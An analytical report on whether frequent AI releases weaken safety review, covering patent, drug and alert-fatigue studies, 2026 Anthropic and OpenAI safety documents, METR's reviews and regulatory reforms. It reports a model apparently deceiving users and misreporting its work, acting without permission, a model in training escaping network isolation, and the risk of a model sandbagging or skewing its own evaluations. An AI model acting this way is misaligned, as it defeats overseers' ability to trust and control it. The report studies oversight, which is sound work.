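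Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed the same examiners through a series of promotions that cut their time to review each application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the data covered 1.4 million applications, and examiners at a senior grade had a grant rate 29% higher than those at a junior one. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination times would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

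Following the same examiners as they are promoted rules out the explanation that the office promotes lenient people. The additional patents are of poor quality, which counts against another explanation, that promoted examiners grant more patents because they have more experience and recognise good applications sooner.

What happens when reviewers run out of time matters as much as how much time they have. If a nuclear plant can't run until a regulator approves it, a shortage of reviewer time causes delay instead of bad approvals. Whatever its policy says about the burden of proof, an AI developer that has announced a launch date is closer to the patent office, where an application is granted unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse it.

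Drug regulators are a closer match for safety case reviewers because they review evidence of safety, but the research on them is disputed. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted review deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later came off the market or needed a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 3% of other drugs.

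The FDA disputed the data. Janet Woodcock, its director of drug evaluation, said the deadlines were "guidelines" and the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter then admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005: 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13), against 5% of 226 others (about 11). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but reclassifying a few drugs can change its size considerably.

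The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported an FDA official's statement that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, but the share was only 28% in Carpenter's corrected data.

A deeper problem is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would tend to end up near the deadline and might cause more harm later even if the deadline had no effect on reviewers. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and found the association again. They suspected that the harm arose in the last stage of review, when staff were short of time to settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this analysis omitted obvious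 confounding factors and contained errors. In their corrected data, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending his own result, so both sides had a stake in the outcome.

Regulators also rush towards dates nobody has imposed on them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8.5% if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved just before these dates had more adverse effects, including deaths, especially the drugs regulators had rushed most. This partly answers the objection to Carpenter's work, because the date of a holiday has nothing to do with how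 difficult a drug is to review, but regulators can still choose which applications to finish before the holiday.

These drug studies are about deadlines, not about having too many documents. The 1992 agreement even gave the FDA money for more reviewers. An AI developer that releases often could face both problems, but the drug evidence applies only to deadlines.

### Repeated text

Doctors dismiss most of the reminders their computers show them, such as that a patient is due for a vaccination. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations. One was overload, or too much information to sort through. The other was habituation, which they call desensitisation, meaning that people respond less to a reminder the longer they have been seeing it. They used records of about 1.27 million reminders shown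 to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same person had already seen the same reminder about the same patient that year. For every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, clinicians became 10% less likely to accept a reminder. On that estimate, a clinician whose reminders were 35% repeats would be about a third less likely to accept one than a clinician whose reminders were 15% repeats. Acceptance also fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit.

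But there was little sign of habituation over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one drew a strong response that later weakened. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the response probably weakened because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to reminders about a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also found no effect from the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year, though this is a crude measure of workload and they had no data on time pressure.

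They think clinicians had learned that repeated reminders rarely contained anything new. Dismissing them would then be sensible, since a doctor with a good reason to dismiss a reminder in March usually still has that reason in April. The records could not show which dismissals were mistakes.

Skipping a repeated reminder loses little because it concerns the same patient, but skipping repeated text in a safety case is riskier. In the network example, the repeated sentence covered a model that nobody had tested, so a reviewer who skipped it would have approved an unsupported claim. Small, frequent updates give reviewers more repeated text to skip.

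Asking reviewers whether they feel tired might not reveal the problem. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said that poor alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on the alerts. Reviewers who have stopped relying on safety cases may likewise not find them tiring to read.

### Rare flaws

Reviewers can also miss a flaw because they rarely see one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that a picture contained none, which suggests that they stopped searching sooner.

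*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses, and that people miss far fewer when they can correct their answers. But according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The paper also reports that most attempts to reduce the effect have struggled.

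Frequent re-issue can reduce the share of safety cases that contain a flaw. Suppose that changes to a system introduce one serious flaw a year. If the developer issues one safety case a year, every safety case contains a flaw. If it splits the same changes among 12 releases, each with its own safety case, only one in 12 contains a flaw, and the reviewer finds nothing in the other 11. The problem is worse when the developer is more careful, because reviewers see even fewer flaws.

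Finding small mistakes in most documents may not keep reviewers alert to rarer, more serious ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a luggage-screening game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects test dates all day might be no better at noticing that a developer has left out a whole hazard.

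### A company where review thinned and nothing seemed to break

The evidence so far suggests that overloaded reviewers let more bad work through, but a recent study of software engineers complicates this. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI coding tools. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

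The company reached its target. The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

Reviews slowed, as the queue formula would predict. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours. The delays then shrank because fewer pull requests went through a careful review. Among those that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

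| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra work with approvals that take a few seconds. However, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval.

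Yet quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change declined a little. Developers were no more likely than usual to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes, once the researchers allowed for how busy the developers were.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality because reviewers decide it. Reverts are better evidence, since someone had to notice a problem after the change took effect. Reverts did not rise, as they should have if the missing reviews had been catching many obvious faults. So either many of those reviews had been catching few faults, or the AI reviewers caught the same ones. Either would be evidence against the assumption that less human review always means worse results.

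A flat revert rate cannot show whether reviewers missed more of the rare, serious flaws that matter most in a safety case. Suppose one change in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw and careful review catches half of these flaws. The 196,212 pull requests would then contain about 20 of them, and stopping human review would let through about 10 more. Even if engineers later found and reversed all 10, the revert rate would rise by only about 0.005 percentage points. He and colleagues also warn that their measures cover only a short period and miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain.

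An engineer can also undo a faulty software change within minutes, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them.

This was one company with generous budgets, but review is similarly thin in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project members closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review, and approved them faster when they came from people with little stake in the code than when they came from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and that the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave every contributor equal weight. This suggests that the least-reviewed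 work came from a few very prolific contributors, so volume may matter more than who or what wrote the code.

### How far this applies to safety cases

The finding about time limits probably transfers best to safety review. Patent examiners, like safety reviewers, are experts who read technical documents and compare claims with evidence, and Frakes and Wasserman could compare the same examiners under different time limits. The size of the effect may not transfer, because cutting a 19-hour patent examination by a tenth could weaken it more than cutting a safety review from four weeks to three, if the reviewer usually finds little in the last week.

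The visual search results need more caution when applied to safety review. The people in those experiments decided within seconds, while a safety reviewer can reread a passage, question the writers and ask a colleague to check it. These checks should reduce misses caused by haste. But a flaw in a safety case is often an omission, like the allergic reactions that the insulin pump's makers left off their list of hazards. A reviewer can't find an omission by looking harder at the page, so expecting few flaws might do more damage in safety review than in luggage screening.

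Habituation has the weakest support, and the obvious way to prevent it, bringing in reviewers who haven't seen the earlier versions, makes reviews slower. An outside reviewer reading an AI developer's risk report (its periodic assessment of the risk from its models) for the first time, for example, has no old passages to skip but needs longer to understand the system. If a newcomer took six weeks over a safety case that the regular team could review in four, and a new case arrived every eight weeks on average, the average time to finish a review, including time spent waiting, would rise from 8 weeks to 24. The developer would then be under more pressure to shorten the reviews.

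## AI developers' safety documents at the release pace of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic released at least eleven AI models between 5 February and 9 November 2026, an average of about one every four weeks. At that pace, the single review team in the queue example, which needed four weeks per document, could never clear its backlog. Real developers have more than one team, and some models need less work than others, so the example shows only that this kind of pressure is plausible.

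Most of the safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in this period are system cards and risk reports. Few are full safety cases, but they serve the same purpose of explaining why the developer thinks a model is safe enough to release.

### How often Anthropic releases models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) is dated 24 November 2025, and Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. The table shows the later releases with an exact date on Anthropic's own pages: *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

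| Model | Release date in 2026 | Days since the row above | Other models released in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 145 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 84 | Opus 5, Fable 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 48 | Sonnet 5.5 |

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so the table counts each pair once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) gives only the month, September, so Opus 5.5 came at most 21 days later.

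Counting only the Opus models gives a fairer idea of the pace. Anthropic released four successors to Opus 4.6 in 229 days, an average of one every 57 days. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was 73 days, but one earlier gap is too little evidence to say that releases sped up.

Some releases need less safety work than others. Sonnet 5 performed close to Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, and was much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than Anthropic's current Opus models. A safety team could reasonably argue that Sonnet 5 was no more dangerous than a model the company had already assessed. Anthropic still published a separate system card for it.

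### What the law requires

The law now requires some of this documentation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. In Europe, the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act asks for a similar document, a Safety and Security Model Report. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) explained how it intends to comply with both, with details in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

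OpenAI commits there to updating a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that raise the risk, and a serious incident. Separately, it decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary in any of three situations:

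- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's definition.

Because of the exemption for an upcoming release, the faster a company releases models, the less often it would have to reconsider the ones people are already using. A developer could skip a six-monthly update that falls within a month of its next release. If it released a more capable model every 57 days, as Anthropic did with Opus, it could skip about half of these updates, compared with about one in six if it released a new model every six months. The exemption spares writers from revising a document about a model that customers may soon stop using, but the older model can stay on sale after the new one arrives.

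The exemption for similarly safe models depends on how good the assessment of the other model was, which is a weakness of any argument from a past approval.

The framework also helps guard against copied text. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A writer who reuses the justification for a later model can then check whether any of those conditions has occurred. In the invented network example, the record might have read "valid until further training improves the model's use of software tools", and the writer of version 2 would have known to repeat the test.

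### The Opus 4.6 system card

The clearest published admission of haste is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested the model, analyse the results and fix problems. It recognised that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence how its own abilities were measured, and warned that teams on compressed timelines "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

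Anthropic thought this had not been a significant risk because it considered models trained under its current practices unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But the second finding came partly from tests that Opus 4.6 may have helped to repair. If the model had interfered with them, Anthropic might also have found nothing. Tests by outsiders are harder for a model to influence in this way, and the card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs.

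The Opus 4.6 card shows a different kind of problem in how Anthropic ruled out a dangerous ability. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it requires at each level of capability, includes a threshold for AI research and development. A model crosses it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company could easily rule this out for models that scored below set levels on benchmark tasks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job, even with the tooling improvements they expected in the near future, though some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful tooling.

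This resembles the history of the Shuttle's engines, where a new standard replaced one that the hardware could no longer meet. There is a good argument for the change, since a benchmark of short tasks is weak evidence about months of research, and Anthropic had intended it only as an early warning. But the conclusion stayed the same when the evidence meant to support it ran out, and a reader cannot tell what survey result would have changed it.

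Anthropic also took a precaution that NASA did not. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard required for models that cross the threshold, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult judgement about capabilities. It prepared the report for Opus 4.6 and said it would publish it shortly after the launch.

The Opus 4.6 card reuses some text from the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic "largely retained" the descriptions of tests run on both models, and referred readers to the older card for its method of removing test questions from training data. This kind of reuse is harmless because Anthropic ran the tests again on the new model. On a test of command-line work, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, against 59.8% for Opus 4.5.

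In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also quoted a paragraph from the Opus 4.5 card, released 73 days earlier, which warned that ruling out the thresholds with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Repeating the warning was honest, but it shows that the difficulty remained. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risks, and its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress because Opus 4.6 had saturated all of them, scoring close to 100% on one. Repeating a test that every new model passes adds almost nothing to a safety document, even if the team runs it faithfully.

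Anthropic tested many snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training and counted the highest score that any of them achieved on tests of dangerous abilities, which makes the card harder to dismiss as paperwork. Extra attempts make an unfavourable result more likely here, because one capable snapshot is enough to raise the score, whereas they make a favourable result more likely in the earlier example of a team that repeats a failed test until it passes. This only works for abilities. Counting the worst snapshot would make less sense for a model's honesty, since later training is meant to correct the faults of earlier snapshots.

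### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's documents about Opus 4.6 and publicly disagreed with parts of both.

METR's first review, on 12 March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that several claims behind this conclusion were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

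The second review, on 8 May, covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report on models that automate research. METR again accepted the conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support it. It listed several faults:

- The staff survey was small, its questions were not detailed enough, and its framing could have influenced the answers.
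- METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.
- Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".
- Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

The missing answer is the most embarrassing of these and probably the least important. If the survey was the one described in the system card, the 16 people were a random sample of staff, and none of them thinks the model could do the job, the true share of staff who think so could still be as high as about 17% at the usual 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is about 18%. The more serious doubt is whether employees would have said "yes" if the model had been capable enough. If they would not, the survey could not have revealed the danger, however many people it included.

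METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. It came to agree because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. In the March review, METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

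So when Anthropic released the model, the documents did not fully support their conclusions, and later experience with the model supplied part of the missing support. Using that experience is sound, since an assessor should use all the evidence available. But it could not inform the decision to release, because on 5 February nobody had seen the model in public use. It is also weaker evidence about sabotage, which a capable model would try to hide, than about visible faults.

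The reviews also came late, 35 and 92 days after the release of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had released newer models by the time the second one appeared. A review that finds the evidence inadequate after the release can still improve the next document, as these may have done. Anthropic sent METR revised versions of both documents, and METR expected the public versions to change in similar ways. In one sense, this is evidence that the documents were more than paperwork, since Anthropic changed the text in response to criticism, though not the conclusion.

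### The card for Opus 5.5

By September, some of these problems had eased. The evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic says it broadened its own alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argues instead that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. That partly answers METR's complaint that a speed-up had been neglected. METR may not be the reason Anthropic added the measure, since the Opus 4.6 card already had a short section on acceleration.

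For misalignment, Anthropic writes in the summary of the card that its overall assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophe is low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". Anthropic now writes periodic risk reports as well as a card for each model. The August report came before the release of Opus 5.5, which according to Anthropic matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. A reader who wants to check the claim therefore has to open the August report and judge whether its reasoning covers a newer model. Version 3 in the network example also cited an older document, but Anthropic ran new alignment tests on Opus 5.5, so its reference can stand for an argument that stayed the same while the evidence changed. Whether the old argument still fits depends on what Anthropic assumed about future models in the August report.

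The argument about biological weapons is easier to check because Anthropic explicitly claims that Opus 5.5 is no more dangerous than the older Mythos 5.1 and supports this with new tests. It found only modest differences between the two models, and noted that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

The card's executive summary also reports unfavorable results. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agentic work less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. A team writing only to obtain approval would have little reason to include these findings in the summary.

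Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model that fails its assessment gets no card. The cards therefore cannot show how often a developer decides against release, and evidence of those decisions has to come from other sources.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press called this a delay, while the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release.

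The Journal, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission. It sometimes misreported what it had or had not done for a user, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

This is the best public evidence from 2026 that a developer's assessment can stop a release. OpenAI decided less than a month after it started releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a short interval did not prevent the decision. The short interval may even have helped, because OpenAI had a recent model to compare, and a worse result is easier to notice next to a better one from the previous month. A developer also loses less by cancelling one version when another is likely to follow soon. OpenAI hopes to continue training from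 the same base model, and Mowshowitz thought that the company could do without this version.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests openly, in ways that would have annoyed customers, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that hides its faults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Commercial judgement and safety both favoured the decision, so the episode does not show what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were also a popular product.

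The decision also did not come from a formal safety case, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on the same day, but they cover training and not the release of a model.

### OpenAI's turn to safety cases

OpenAI had already slowed down before September. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gives two reasons: the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and used the time to make its research environments more secure.

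A month later, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty setting to get past the company's network isolation and reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A claim written after the August improvements that "models in training cannot reach the internet" would have been wrong by then. OpenAI has since told its strongest models to keep attacking the isolation system to find gaps. This gives fresh evidence for the claim between releases, as long as the attacking models are at least as capable as the models the system has to contain.

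In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. New and unpredictable abilities can appear at each level of capability. The guidelines include several measures that address the causes of paperwork:

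- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run.
- Staff record dissenting views and try to imagine in advance how the run could go wrong.
- The managers in charge of a training run answer for its safety case, including in their performance reviews.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The details of the vetoes, performance reviews and alerts come from IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Giving each reviewer a veto is a real change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. An automatic pause is stronger still, because it makes stopping the default when reviewers are overloaded, the opposite of the patent office's default.

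The weakness of these guidelines is that they cover only one stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover a model's internal use or its public release, where the pressure of a launch date is greatest.

OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It says that new processes such as safety cases "slow the pace of model releases", and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back to allow more time. OpenAI gives no figures for the delay, and it benefits from a reputation for caution. If the statement is true, though, the second step from frequent release to paperwork, in which the review shrinks to fit a fixed schedule, does not happen at OpenAI.

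### Sceptics and defenders

Mowshowitz welcomed both decisions but doubted they were enough. He thought the release cycle had become too fast, and suggested that Anthropic hold off on releasing a new Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about six weeks later. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list that would put the company far ahead of current practice, and said nobody yet knows how to write a proper safety case for frontier training.

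His main objection was that following the whole list would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about enumerating risks, presumably because a list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, which is how the insulin pump's makers missed allergic reactions. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. If only successful misbehaviour counts, a team re-issuing its safety case can report a clean record while the model keeps trying, much as the Shuttle's managers counted flights that landed safely and overlooked the damaged seals.

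Defenders of safety cases can accept most of this. Buhl and colleagues hold that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release, and see a safety case as one way to do so. On that view, safety cases are meant to make reviews like METR's possible. Because Anthropic had written down its argument, METR could say that the survey did not support it. Had Anthropic only given an assurance of thorough testing, outsiders would have had no argument to criticise. Feakins and colleagues describe the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as still "nascent", so the weak documents of 2026 may be early attempts that will improve.

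This defence depends on someone reading the document in time and on the developer acting on what they find. Acting is harder when competitors do not wait. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. It did not specify how anyone would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision unrelated to any safety incident.

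### Haste and ritual

The evidence from 2026 points more to haste than to ritual, and the two need different remedies. A hurried team runs fewer tests, checks its software less carefully and misses some faults, but it can still stop the release if it finds a serious one. A team performing a ritual reaches the favourable conclusion whatever it finds.

A hurried version of the working process in the first section might still pass 95% of safe systems but also pass 50% of unsafe ones instead of 20% (the 50% is invented too), because it has cut tests that would have found many of the faults. The likelihood ratio would fall from 4.75 to 1.9, so a favourable document would be much weaker evidence of safety, but still some evidence, unlike one from the paperwork version. Giving the hurried team three more weeks might restore most of the lost value, while the paperwork team would probably spend the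 time improving the document.

By this distinction, Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests and the miscounted survey answer are both signs of haste, because a team with more time could have avoided them. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer on a fast schedule can still refuse a release, at least when the faults are visible. Anthropic came closest to ritual when it replaced benchmarks with a staff survey, because it kept its conclusion after losing the original support and did not say what survey answer would have overturned that conclusion.

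Skipping tests in haste can also become routine over several releases. If a team skips a test for lack of time, nobody may expect it at the next release, and by the release after that the safety conclusion may no longer depend on it. Successive system cards are public, so a researcher could look for this by listing the tests behind each safety claim and marking which ones the developer repeated, replaced or dropped. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would be more informative than measuring how much text the cards share, because reusing a description does no harm if the developer ran the test again.

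## Which features of a release schedule do the damage

A developer that releases a model every few weeks usually also announces launch dates in advance, writes a whole new document each time and loses money if it refuses a release. Any of these could weaken a safety case by itself. Regulators have sometimes changed how often companies must submit safety documents, which gives some evidence about the effect of frequency separately from the other features.

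### Fewer safety cases for oil platforms

The 1992 regulations that followed the Piper Alpha disaster required British offshore operators to submit a new safety case every three years, according to the law firm CMS's *Proposed replacement of Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (2004). Since April 2006, one safety case has lasted for the life of an installation, but the operator needs the regulator's acceptance before making a significant ("material") change. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* also required a thorough review at least every five years and whenever the regulator ordered one.

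The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wanted to relieve unnecessary burdens, make safety cases more useful to operators and move staff from assessing documents to inspecting installations. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) illustrates the difference for a production installation that operates for 25 years:

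| Reason for submitting a safety case | 1992 rules | 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 |
| Start of operation | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly update | 6 | 0 |
| Material change | 4 | 4 |
| Joint work with another installation | 3 | 0 |
| Dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **6** |

Six of the ten submissions that disappeared had been due on a fixed schedule. HSE kept all four submissions that followed a change to the installation. Every new AI model is a material change, so developers would still have to write a safety case for each one under a similar reform. The offshore reform is more relevant to documents due on a set date, such as periodic risk reports.

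HSE concluded that the reform had met its aims, and argued that inspectors who spend more time on site prevent a culture of "paper safety" from developing. But HSE was reviewing its own reform 14 years later, and it deliberately kept the review light. By then, newer rules covered every working installation, so no operators were left under the 2005 rules. HSE relied on an expert's desk study and on surveys in which 45 of 49 people agreed that safety cases were the most effective way to control major hazards. Those answers don't show whether safety cases improved once operators stopped resubmitting them every three years, and HSE did not compare their quality before and after.

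### Railways and ethics boards

Britain replaced its railway safety cases in the same month. Mainline operators must now maintain a safety management system (their arrangements for controlling risk) and obtain a certificate showing that the regulator has accepted it. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) lists reasons including a European directive, the chance to merge several sets of rules, and recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash. The government also wanted less bureaucracy and more on-site checks.

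This reform changed too much at once to isolate the effect of frequency. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* (2016) describes the new requirement as similar to the old one. An independent study that ended in 2010 concluded that the reform had met, or was on the way to meeting, most of its objectives, but its final survey drew only 23 replies from 80 invitations. In 2015, 71% of 56 respondents agreed that the rules were working well. Some operators, mainly of light and slow railways, complained of higher costs and more paperwork. These surveys measured satisfaction, which could rise even if operators had become less critical of their own safety.

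American research ethics boards, which approve studies on human subjects, went through a change closer to the offshore one. They used to review every continuing study at least once a year. Since 2019, the revised Common Rule, the federal policy on such research, has not required yearly review for most minimal-risk studies or for studies with only data analysis left. A board that wants to keep reviewing such a study must record its reasons. Researchers must still get approval for changes and report unexpected problems.

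The federal agencies wanted boards to spend less time on low-risk studies and more on studies that could harm people. Like HSE, they dropped reviews triggered by the calendar and kept those triggered by a change. The decision shows that they thought annual review was worth little for low-risk studies. Finding out what those reviews had been catching would require comparing the problems boards discovered before and after the agencies dropped them.

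### Paperwork on a slow schedule

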